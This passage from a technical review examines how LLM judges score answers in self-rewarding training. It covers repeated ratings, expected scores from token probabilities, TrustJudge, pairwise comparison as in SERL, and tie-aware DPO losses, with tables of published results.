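Random error makes the difference visible in the averages. With the error of 0.5 from the earlier example, the better answer gets a 5 in 34.5% of ratings and the worse answer in 21.2%. Over many ratings, their averages approach about 4.29 and 4.10, almost exactly the answers' qualities.

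### How many ratings it takes

The table shows how often the two averages are in the right order if errors in different ratings are independent. The last two rows use a normal approximation.

| Ratings per answer | Right order | Reversed | Tied | Right order if a coin flip breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 18% | 48% | 58% |
| 3 | 52% | 21% | 26% | 66% |
| 11 | 73% | 16% | 11% | 79% |
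| 46 | 94% | 4% | 2% | 95% |

Three ratings remove nearly half of the ties, but some of those ties become reversed pairs, so slightly more attempts end in a reversed pair. Even so, 71% of the pairs are correct, compared with 66% after one rating.

With this much random error, averaging recovers most of the accuracy lost to rounding. Unrounded scores would give the right order 69% of the time with three ratings and 83% with eleven. Reaching 95% would take 34 unrounded ratings, compared with 46 rounded ones.

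Averaging helps a steadier judge much less. With a random error of 0.1, one unrounded rating per answer would rank the two answers correctly 92% of the time. But on a whole-number scale, almost every rating of either answer is a 4, so the averages of three ratings tie in 93% of attempts.

Averaging is also less effective near the maximum score. For two answers with true qualities of 5.2 and 5.0, the average ratings settle at 4.92 and 4.84. This gap is less than half the true one, and ranking the two answers correctly 95% of the time takes about 90 ratings.

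### Repeated ratings in practice

Yuan and colleagues averaged 3 ratings per answer. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* averaged 11, because in early experiments more ratings gave a similar or worse correlation with human judgments. In the example above, going from 11 ratings to 46 would still have helped a lot. The lack of any gain in those experiments suggests that the judge repeats most of the remaining errors every time, although the answers may also have been easier to separate than in the example.

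Sampling settings can limit the variation that averaging needs. Yuan and colleagues sampled ratings at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words even more likely, and with a "top-p" of 0.9, which drops the least likely words once the more likely ones cover 90% of the probability. If a judge gives the score 4 a probability above 90% after writing its justification, it will always write 4. Any variation in the score can then come only from differences between the justifications.

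*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) measured how averaging affects ties. The judges scored four answers to each of 1,753 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10, and a judge counted as right only if the correct answer alone had the highest average.

| GPT-5.4 as judge | Accuracy | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| One rating | 71.7% | 20.4% |
| Average of eight ratings | 81.5% | 4.5% |

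If these are ties for the highest score, a wrong answer won outright on about 8% of prompts with one rating and 14% with eight. Averaging therefore settled ties on about 16% of prompts, in favour of the correct answer on roughly 10% and a wrong one on 6%. That is better than guessing, but it also adds wrong choices, as in the calculation above.

Weaker judges gained more from the eight ratings: accuracy rose by 14.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 19.1 for GPT-5.4 nano. All three models got most of their gain from just three ratings. Eight ratings from the full model cost five times as much as one. Adding a sentence to the prompt about what matters for the type of task cost almost nothing. With a single rating, this raised the full model's accuracy to 74.7% and cut ties to 17.4%.

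Repeated ratings from one model are less useful than ratings from several people because they share more of the same mistakes. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), one GPT-5 judge matched the average human rating about as well as two randomly chosen participants did together. Adding more participants improved the match substantially, while averaging more GPT-5 ratings helped only modestly.

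Repeated scores also often vary little, which limits what averaging can recover. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored eight versions of each of 39 tables three times. All three scores were identical for 68.6% of the 312 versions. Even so, the top-scoring version or versions stayed the same across the three rounds for only 41% of tables, because a few changed scores can change which version scores highest.

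Sunkavalli traced most of the variation between a judge's repeated ratings to the sampling temperature. If this variation comes from drawing scores at random from the judge's probabilities, a program can read those probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated ratings.

### The expected score

Just before a judge writes its score, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or number. If $p_k$ is the probability of the score $k$, the expected score is

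$$
\text{expected score} = \frac{\sum_k k\,p_k}{\sum_k p_k}
$$

Dividing by the sum leaves out any probability the judge gave to words that aren't scores. The result equals the average of an unlimited number of scores drawn from the same probabilities, but it takes only one pass through the model.

Suppose a judge gives three answers these invented probabilities:

| Score | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
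|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Most likely score | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Expected score | 4.30 | 4.10 | 4.30 |

A judge that always writes its most likely score would give A and B the same score, although their expected scores differ by 0.2. A and C have the same expected score even though the judge is far less certain about C, so an expected score also discards some information.

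Wang and colleagues, who compared the 9-point and 99-point scales discussed earlier, also tested whether the expected score ranks answers better than the most likely score. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons across four judges, several ways of judging and two benchmarks. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when the judge scored each answer separately on a 1-to-9 scale, with half credit for ties.

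| Judge | Most likely score, reasoning first | Expected score, reasoning first | Most likely score, no reasoning | Expected score, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from ties. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs and Llama's on 35%. On those tied pairs, the expected score picked the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. On the other pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate. Whole-number scores were therefore hiding real differences, although the expected score would put about three in ten of the recovered pairs in the wrong order.

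With expected scores, lengthening the scale from 9 to 99 points lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.0% to 86.7% and left Llama's unchanged at 79.3%.

Wang and colleagues also tried a risk-averse version, which subtracts a measure of how far the score might fall below its expected value. In the invented example, this lowers A from 4.30 to 3.93 and C from 4.30 to 3.58, breaking the tie in favour of A, the answer the judge is surer about. When the judges gave no written reasoning, the risk-averse version improved accuracy on RewardBench by only about half a point for GPT-4o and Llama.

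Girrbach and colleagues likewise found that expected scores on a ten-point scale usually matched or beat written scores, with gains of up to 5 percentage points in average accuracy, even though the researchers broke ties between written scores at random. But the method depends on the quality of the probabilities. It worked poorly for Qwen3 14B and failed for Prometheus-v2, which didn't follow the instruction to reply with only a number. For such judges, a small classifier using the model's internal activations recovered some of the lost information, but training one requires labelled examples.

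#### What written reasoning does to the probabilities

When a judge explains its reasoning first, the explanation largely determines the score. If the explanation ends by praising a "clear and complete answer with minor gaps," the number that follows is easy to predict. Wang and colleagues measured the spread of the score probabilities by their average standard deviation. Converted to a scale from 0 to 5, it was about 0.2 with reasoning and 0.5 without for GPT-4o, and 0.3 and 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B.

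When the probabilities are less spread out across scores, the expected score is closer to the most likely score and can add less information. For Llama, using the expected score improved accuracy by 3.1 points with reasoning and 7.1 points without it.

In self-rewarding training, Yuan and colleagues' judge writes a justification before its score, so switching to expected scores would probably recover less than the best results in the table suggest. Removing the justification would spread the probabilities more widely across the scores, but it might also make the judge less accurate, because the judge learned from examples that include one.

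Averaging several sampled ratings draws on a different kind of variation, because each rating comes with a new justification. A program could combine the two methods by sampling several justifications, computing the expected score after each and averaging the results. Wang and colleagues didn't test that combination or train a model on any of their scores.

### TrustJudge

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) combined expected scores with a longer scale and trained models on the result. The judge rates an answer on a 100-point scale. The program rescales the probabilities of the possible scores to add up to 1, computes the expected score and converts it to the original five-point range.

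The main test measured how often a judge's scores conflicted with its own direct comparisons. A pair of answers counted as a conflict in any of these cases:

- The answers had different scores, but the comparison preferred the lower-scored answer or declared a tie.
- The answers had equal scores, but the comparison preferred one of them.

The test used about 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the share of conflicts fell from 23.32% with ordinary five-point scores to 14.89% with TrustJudge. An ablation measured how much each change contributed.

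| Judge | Five-point scores | Expected score on five points | 100-point scale | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% | 26.10% | 24.54% | 23.75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% | 17.08% | 17.94% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 25.50% | 24.01% | 22.60% |

Each change alone achieved between 46% and 87% of the full method's reduction, depending on the judge. For all three judges, the two separate reductions add up to more than the full one, so the changes partly overlap. Both produce fewer ties, which lowers the conflict rate almost automatically, because a pair counts as a conflict whenever its two scores tie but the comparison has a winner. Breaking such ties with a coin flip would resolve half of these conflicts without adding any information about quality. If 17% of the pairs were of this kind, coin flips alone would lower the conflict rate by about 8.5 points, roughly as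 much as TrustJudge did for Llama-3.1-70B. Breaking a tie can also create a conflict if the comparison was a tie too, but this offsets only part of the reduction.

Fewer conflicts also don't show that the scores are more accurate, because the judge's comparisons can be wrong. TrustJudge tested accuracy separately by counting how often each method's score was closer to a human-verified reference score. Its method was closer than ordinary scoring only about half the time: in 45% to 57% of cases on the five-point scale, depending on the judge, and in 52% to 56% on the 100-point scale.

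The improvement was also smaller in a test with three judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Conflicts fell from 23.3% to 20.6% on average across eight types of task, but rose very slightly on mathematics.

#### Training on the scores

The training test more directly addresses whether finer scores produce better pairs. The team first trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on about 6,000 examples of answering and judging. Several language models then answered 5,000 questions, and the team ran DPO on pairs built from either five-point scores or expected scores on a 100-point scale. The table shows the results on AlpacaEval 2.

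| Model and training | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before DPO | 11.17% | 7.95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, five-point scores | 19.13% | 20.93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, expected scores on 100 points | 20.52% | 24.16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before DPO | 11.92% | 8.07% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, five-point scores | 16.82% | 15.09% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, expected scores on 100 points | 18.54% | 18.76% |

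Finer scores raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.39 points for Llama and 1.72 for Qwen. Ordinary five-point scores accounted for 85% of the total improvement for Llama and 74% for Qwen. The extra gains could be due to chance, since the test had 805 questions, although both models improved. Win rates without the length correction rose by more than three points, which suggests that the finer scores also favoured longer answers.

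Because the answers came from several models, they probably varied more in quality than one model's answers to the same prompt would. Coarse scores would then tie less often than in self-rewarding training, leaving fewer lost pairs for finer scores to recover. Finer scores could therefore help more in a real self-rewarding run, but the extra pairs would also be closer in quality and harder to order correctly. The test covered one round of DPO, so it can't show whether finer scores help or harm the next round's judge.

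### Rewards from the model's own probabilities

Some methods drop the rating scale altogether and compute a reward directly from probabilities. These rewards take so many values that ties almost disappear.

#### The probability of "Yes"

In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked a model whether an answer was correct or suitable. Their reward was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". On RewardBench, Mistral-7B-Instruct ranked pairs correctly 78.1% of the time with this reward, but only 17.4% of the time with written scores of up to 5. The comparison exaggerates the difference because written scores often tied and ties counted as errors.

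The team also trained models with DPO on pairs of the highest- and lowest-rated of four answers. Mistral-7B-Instruct's average across five benchmarks rose from 53.5 to 54.4 when "Yes" probabilities were used to rate the answers. It fell to 48.0 with written scores and to 53.1 with a separate reward model. Each result comes from a single run on 4,000 prompts.

The reward was very sensitive to the wording of the question. Garg and colleagues used different questions for chat, code, mathematics and safety. When they deliberately used questions meant for other domains, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on mathematics dropped from 56% to 21%. Since these probabilities rarely tie, most of the remaining 79% of pairs must have been ranked in the wrong order.

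#### The log-ratio from DPO

In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the log-ratio from the DPO loss as the reward, an approach they call DICE. They started from two models that had already been trained with DPO on a public preference dataset. Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest rewards formed a pair. For comparison, the researchers had the same models score their own answers from 0 to 5.

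| Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| Written scores, rounds 1 and 2 | 15.4%, 14.1% | 20.3%, 21.8% |
| DICE, rounds 1 and 2 | 19.0%, 20.7% | 25.1%, 27.6% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that written scores did worse on Llama because a 0-to-5 scale is too coarse to separate good answers. But DICE also penalises long answers and mixes in pairs from the original preference dataset. Without either addition, the log-ratio brought Zephyr to only 13.3% in the first round, below the 15.4% from written scores. Adding only the length penalty raised it to 18.9%. Removing ties was therefore not enough to beat coarse scores, and most of the improvement came from correcting the length bias.

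Before the length correction, the chosen answer was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one. Subtracting a small penalty per character reduced the average difference to almost nothing. Doubling the penalty overcorrected, and the trained model's answers shrank to 876 characters while its length-controlled win rate fell to 14.4%.

The log-ratio also depends on good preference training beforehand. Chen and colleagues warn that later training can collapse if this initial training is poor, and they saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds. In the CREAM experiments described earlier, Llama 2 became much worse after two rounds of training on its own log-ratio rankings.

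#### The probability of the answer itself

The simplest reward is the log-probability the model gives to an answer. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this reward mathematically. It strengthens answers to which the model already gives high probability, which can help when those answers tend to be good but entrenches mistakes when they don't. Without a correction for length, it tends to favour short answers, because every extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1.

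Fu and colleagues prove that a single round can fail when the starting model spreads its probability over many answers, and that this dependence on the starting model fades exponentially over further rounds. In their analysis of a single round, failure means the updated model gives its most likely answer a probability of one half or less. This measures the model's confidence, not the quality of its answer, so a model that became confident in a wrong answer would count as a success.

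## Is it better to compare answers directly, or to train on the ties?

Averages and expected scores are ways to find finer differences in the ratings of single answers. A judge can also read two answers side by side and pick the better one, which rarely ends in a tie. A third option is to keep the tied pairs and teach the model that the two answers are about equally good. This makes sense only if the tied answers really are about equal, so it matters whether a judge can tell apart two answers it scored the same.

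### Can a judge separate answers it has scored the same?

Landesberg tested this on the 5,000 four-answer prompts described earlier, using scores that GPT-5 gave without explanation. He compared them with the reference scores released with the data. GPT-5 gave equal scores to 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, while the reference scores tied on only 16.1%. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, but that alone doesn't explain so many ties, because 20 equally common scores would tie on only 5% of pairs.

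Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference at 0.47. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Because differences between prompts inflate the overall figure, Landesberg also measured how much of the possible gain the judge's choices captured:

$$
\text{share of possible gain} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}}
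$$

Here $Q$ is the average reference score of the judge's top-scored answer, a random answer, or the best answer. GPT-5 captured 21.0% of the possible gain, with ties for the top score broken at random. It picked the best answer on 31.6% of prompts, not much better than the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare answers directly on 7,000 pairs that it had also scored one at a time.

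| Method | Tied pairs | Right order, ties left out | Right order, ties at half credit | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0 to 100 | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score but the reference preferred one. These make up about 87% of all the pairs that tied on GPT-5's scores. When GPT-5 compared the answers directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% for pairs with similar reference scores to 94.1% for pairs whose reference scores were far apart. In this test, then, GPT-5 could usually detect a difference between answers it had scored equally.

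Comparisons produced few ties partly because the prompt told GPT-5 to pick a winner unless the answers were truly indistinguishable. That instruction doesn't explain the comparisons' accuracy, because forced guesses would be right only half the time. In 500 of the 7,000 pairs, one answer was deliberately unhelpful, which made the test easier for both methods.

Averaging repeated scores helped much less. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

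### Where comparison did worse

Self-rewarding training requires ranking more than two answers. For 3,741 prompts, Landesberg had comparisons for some pairs of the four answers. Ranking the answers by their wins captured 51.3% of the possible gain, compared with 20.7% for ranking them by score. But almost none of these prompts had comparisons for all six pairs, and in a stricter test that compared all six, ranking by score did better.

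| Judge | Prompts | Gain captured by four scores | Gain captured by six comparisons | Tokens used by comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 2.4 times as many |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 2.1 times as many |

The small samples make this result hard to interpret. GPT-5's scores captured 79.8% of the possible gain here but only 21.0% in the main test, so the two tests must differ in more than the method of judging. Using four of the six comparisons also gave slightly better results than using all six, which suggests that much of the variation is due to chance.

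The choice of judge mattered about as much as the method. On another 500 prompts, scores alone captured 18.6% of the possible gain with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge and 69.4% with GPT-5.2.

Landesberg didn't train any models. The test closest to self-rewarding was the 24-prompt pilot, in which one model wrote all four answers but a different model judged them. Scores captured only 2.2% of the possible gain in the pilot, which didn't include direct comparison.

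### Training on a model's own comparisons

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on its own comparisons. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, writes four answers to each prompt and judges each of the six possible pairs four times, twice in each order. An answer's reward is proportional to the number of comparisons it wins, and a version of GRPO trains the model to make answers with more wins more likely.

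A second reward trains the model as a judge. A verdict earns +1 if its winner ranks higher overall, −1 if its winner ranks lower, and 0 if the two answers have equal rewards. This teaches the judge to be consistent, but it can strengthen a bias that most of its verdicts share.

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 52.37% |
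| Self-rewarding with written scores | 51.29% |
| Online DPO on the model's own comparisons | 54.07% |
| Meta-Rewarding | 54.73% |
| SERL | 59.90% |
| SERL without the reward for judging | 54.50% |
| SERL with each pair shown in one order only | 54.01% |

SERL finished 8.6 points ahead of self-rewarding with written scores, but direct comparison was only one of several differences:

- SERL updates the model continuously instead of in separate rounds of DPO.
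- It trains the judge as well as the answers.
- It counts a comparison only if the two answers differ in length by less than about 20%, and gives more credit for a win by the shorter answer.
- The researchers removed the supervised training on examples of answering and judging that normally comes before self-rewarding. They wanted to compare methods without outside data, but this may have left the scoring judge weaker than usual.

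The online DPO result comes closest to isolating the effect of comparison. Online DPO scored 2.8 points higher than the method that used written scores, about a third of SERL's lead over that method, but, like SERL, it updated the model continuously. Removing the reward for judging lowered SERL's score by 5.4 points, so most of its gain over the untrained model depended on training the judge.

### Order, cycles and cost

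When a judge compares two answers directly, their order can affect the verdict, a source of error that scoring each answer separately avoids. When Ou and colleagues showed each pair in only one order, the judge came to favour whichever answer appeared second.

Suppose a judge picks the better answer 85% of the time when it comes first and 55% of the time when it comes second. Showing each pair once in a random order gives 70% correct labels. An alternative is to show each pair in both orders and keep only the pairs where the judge picks the same answer both times, which works like the agreement filter of Zhou and colleagues. If the errors are independent, this keeps about 54% of the pairs, and 87% of their labels are correct.

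The filter doubles the number of judgments because the judge compares each pair in both orders. The two verdicts contradict each other for 46% of the pairs, so many ties return, but these ties come from comparing the two answers directly.

Comparisons can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Single-answer scores can't do this because numbers have a fixed order. Ou and colleagues say that counting wins resolves cycles, but here each answer has one win, so the three still tie.

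With four answers and one verdict per pair, the six wins can't be divided equally, so the answers can't all tie unless the judge is allowed to declare ties. Even a judge that flipped a coin for every verdict would produce a single best and a single worst answer on 38% of prompts. This is a drawback when the four answers are equally good, because forced comparisons turn the prompt into a preference pair with an arbitrary label. On a coarse scale, the answers would usually get the same rating and the prompt would be dropped.

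Comparing every pair among $n$ answers takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 6 for four answers, 28 for eight and 120 for sixteen. SERL makes 24 comparisons per prompt, while Yuan and colleagues used 12 single-answer ratings. Each comparison prompt also contains two answers instead of one.

DPO needs only the best and worst answers. For four answers, a program can find both with four comparisons: A against B, C against D, the two winners against each other, and the two losers against each other. This works only if the verdicts are reliable, because one wrong verdict in the first round can eliminate the best answer.

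### A preference model that allows ties

DPO normally requires a winner for every pair because the Bradley–Terry model behind it gives ties no probability. In 1967, the statisticians Rao and Kupper extended that model by supposing that a judge declares a tie when the difference it perceives is below a threshold $\alpha$. If $d$ is the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B, then

$$
P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{B wins}) = \sigma(-d-\alpha)
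$$

$$
P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha)
$$

The three probabilities add up to 1. When $\alpha$ is zero, ties disappear and the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses this model in DPO, with $\alpha$ set to $\log 3$, about 1.10, so that two equally good answers tie half the time. If A's reward is 0.5 higher than B's, A wins 35% of the time, B wins 17%, and they tie 48%.

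As in ordinary DPO, the rewards come from the log-ratios between the model and its reference copy, so $d = \beta h_A - \beta h_B$. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of its label:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{win}} = -\log \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\log P(\text{tie})
$$

For a pair with a winner, the gradient factor starts at 0.75 instead of DPO's 0.5, and training widens the gap between the two answers. For a tied pair, the factor is

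$$
\sigma(\alpha-d) - \sigma(\alpha+d)
$$

This factor is zero when the two rewards are equal. If A's reward is higher, the factor is negative (about −0.19 at $d = 0.5$, for example), and training pulls the gap back towards zero.

Before the first update, every gap is zero, so tied pairs have no effect. They begin to matter only when training on other pairs makes the model favour one of the tied answers, and then they restrain training rather than giving it a new direction.

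#### What happens when training ignores ties

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that ignoring ties biases the measured strength of preferences. They consider people who have to choose even when they see no real difference, and so pick at random. If the true reward gap is 2 and $\alpha$ is 1.10, the better answer wins 71% of comparisons, the worse one wins 4%, and 25% are ties. Splitting the ties evenly gives the better answer 83% of the labels, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.6 under the Bradley–Terry model.

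Self-rewarding training drops ties instead of splitting them, which biases the estimate the other way, making preferences look stronger than they are. Among the remaining labels, the better answer wins 94% of the time, and the inferred gap is about 2.8.

### Does training on ties improve the model?

Chen and colleagues tested their losses on translation and summarization. For translation, a model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them against a human translation. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summarization, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as tied.

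Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, which still needed one answer marked as the winner, made the models worse at their tasks. With tie-aware losses, the models' best performance was about the same as with DPO on clear pairs alone, but they reached it while staying closer to the reference model.

The clearest benefit was in how the models classified new translation pairs. The table shows how often the reward gaps gave the right result, using the Rao–Kupper model and $\beta = 0.1$.

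| Training | Clear pairs classified correctly | Tied pairs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| Ordinary DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Tie-aware loss, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% |

After ordinary DPO on clear pairs, the model often strongly favoured one of two nearly equal translations. The standard deviation of its reward gaps on tied pairs was 13.2, compared with 1.3 after tie-aware training. This could matter for methods such as DICE and CREAM, which use the log-ratio from DPO to label the next round's pairs, because a strong but arbitrary preference would look reliable.

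Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, used the same tie model with $\alpha$ set to 0.5, which gives two equally good answers about a one-in-four chance of a tie. They built sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, treating two answers as tied when GPT-4 had given them the same overall quality score. Every set was the same size, so adding ties meant removing clear pairs. The table shows MT-Bench scores out of 10.

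| Share of ties | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, tie-aware | Llama 3-8B, DPO | Llama 3-8B, tie-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

The tie-aware loss beat DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, including both comparisons where the data had no ties. Part of its advantage must therefore come from how the threshold changes training on clear pairs. Mistral did best without ties, and Llama did best with 20% ties. On six sets of knowledge and reasoning questions, the best mixture with ties beat the tie-aware loss without ties by only 0.15 points for Mistral and 0.10 for Llama. These differences are too small to show that ties helped.

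### Real ties and ties made by the scale

Tie-aware losses treat tied answers as about equal, but answers that tie on a coarse scale often differ in quality. With whole-number rounding, a tie-aware loss would teach the model that answers with qualities of 3.6 and 4.4 are equal, but that an answer at 4.55 is better than one at 4.45.

The problem is worse at the top of the scale. Once most answers score 5, a tie-aware loss would penalise the model for starting to favour an excellent answer over a merely good one. Landesberg's results suggest that many of these tie labels would be wrong, because the reference scores differed in about 87% of the pairs that GPT-5 tied.

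A false tie does less damage than a reversed pair, because it pulls the reward gap towards zero but never past it. Suppose the judge picks the better answer in a third of pairs of a certain kind and declares a tie in the rest. With $\alpha$ at 1.10, the gap settles at about 0.78 in favour of the better answer. If training dropped the ties, all the remaining labels would agree and the gap would keep growing. A false tie is therefore worse than a dropped pair, because it weakens a correct preference that the model could have learned from the other pairs.

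Guo and colleagues also used human votes from Chatbot Arena, where voters can declare a tie. With the tie-aware loss, replacing 17% of the clear pairs with these human ties raised Mistral's accuracy on test pairs from 76.8% to 78.5%. Replacing 20% of the UltraFeedback pairs with ties between equal GPT-4 scores lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 76.4%. We would expect this if human ties reflect real equality more often than equal scores do, but the differences are small enough to be chance.

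Before training on a tie, a developer could have the judge compare the two answers in both orders. If the verdicts agree, the answers can form an ordinary preference pair. If the verdicts conflict, the answers are probably too close for the judge to separate reliably, although a strong order effect can also hide a real difference. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tested this check or trained a model on its own scores for its own answers, so the effect of tie-aware losses in self-rewarding training is still unknown.

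### Comparing attempts and ignoring small differences

In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (October 2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues combine direct comparison with a rule for treating close results as ties. They train models to fix software bugs. The model makes eight attempts at each task, and automatic tests decide which ones pass. When all eight fail, the test results give no reason to prefer one over another, just as a prompt whose answers all tie yields no preference pair.

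The model then compares its failed attempts in pairs, choosing the one that made more progress and rating its preference as slight, clear or strong. For eight attempts, the method schedules 20 comparisons instead of all 28, matching attempts with similar numbers of wins as in a Swiss chess tournament. A Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into one score per attempt, and the program expresses each score as a number $z$ of standard deviations from the group's average. It then applies a "soft deadzone":

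$$
u = \text{sign}(z)\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\max(|z|-0.5,\,0)}{0.5}\right)
$$

An attempt within half a standard deviation of the average gets no bonus or penalty. At one standard deviation above the average, $u$ is 0.76. Passing the tests is worth 1, and the bonus or penalty is at most 0.15 after centring and rescaling, so a failed attempt can never score higher than a successful one.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the method raised Qwen3-14B's success rate from 31.0% to 33.2% after 270 training steps and from 32.1% to 34.7% after 400. For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 34.4% to 35.5%. Qwen3-14B scored 30.9% with random bonuses of the same size, so the content of the comparisons mattered. The comparisons added about 20% to the training time.

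The deadzone itself contributed little. The smaller model reached 32.0% without the deadzone or the smooth curve, 32.6% with a sharp-edged deadzone, and 33.2% with the full formula. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations of the same model.

The deadzone also measures differences relative to the group. After dividing by the standard deviation, at least one attempt always lies more than half a standard deviation from the average, unless all the scores are exactly equal. The rule can therefore exclude attempts in the middle of a group, but it still rewards and penalises the extremes when all eight attempts are almost equally good.

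Wu and colleagues also had the model score a group of attempts together from 1 to 5, with ties allowed. This gave no clear improvement in early tests, and they didn't tune it further. Their judge had more information than one in ordinary self-rewarding training, because it was given a correct fix for each bug when comparing attempts. Open-ended prompts have no such reference, and no automatic tests to limit the effect of a wrong comparison.
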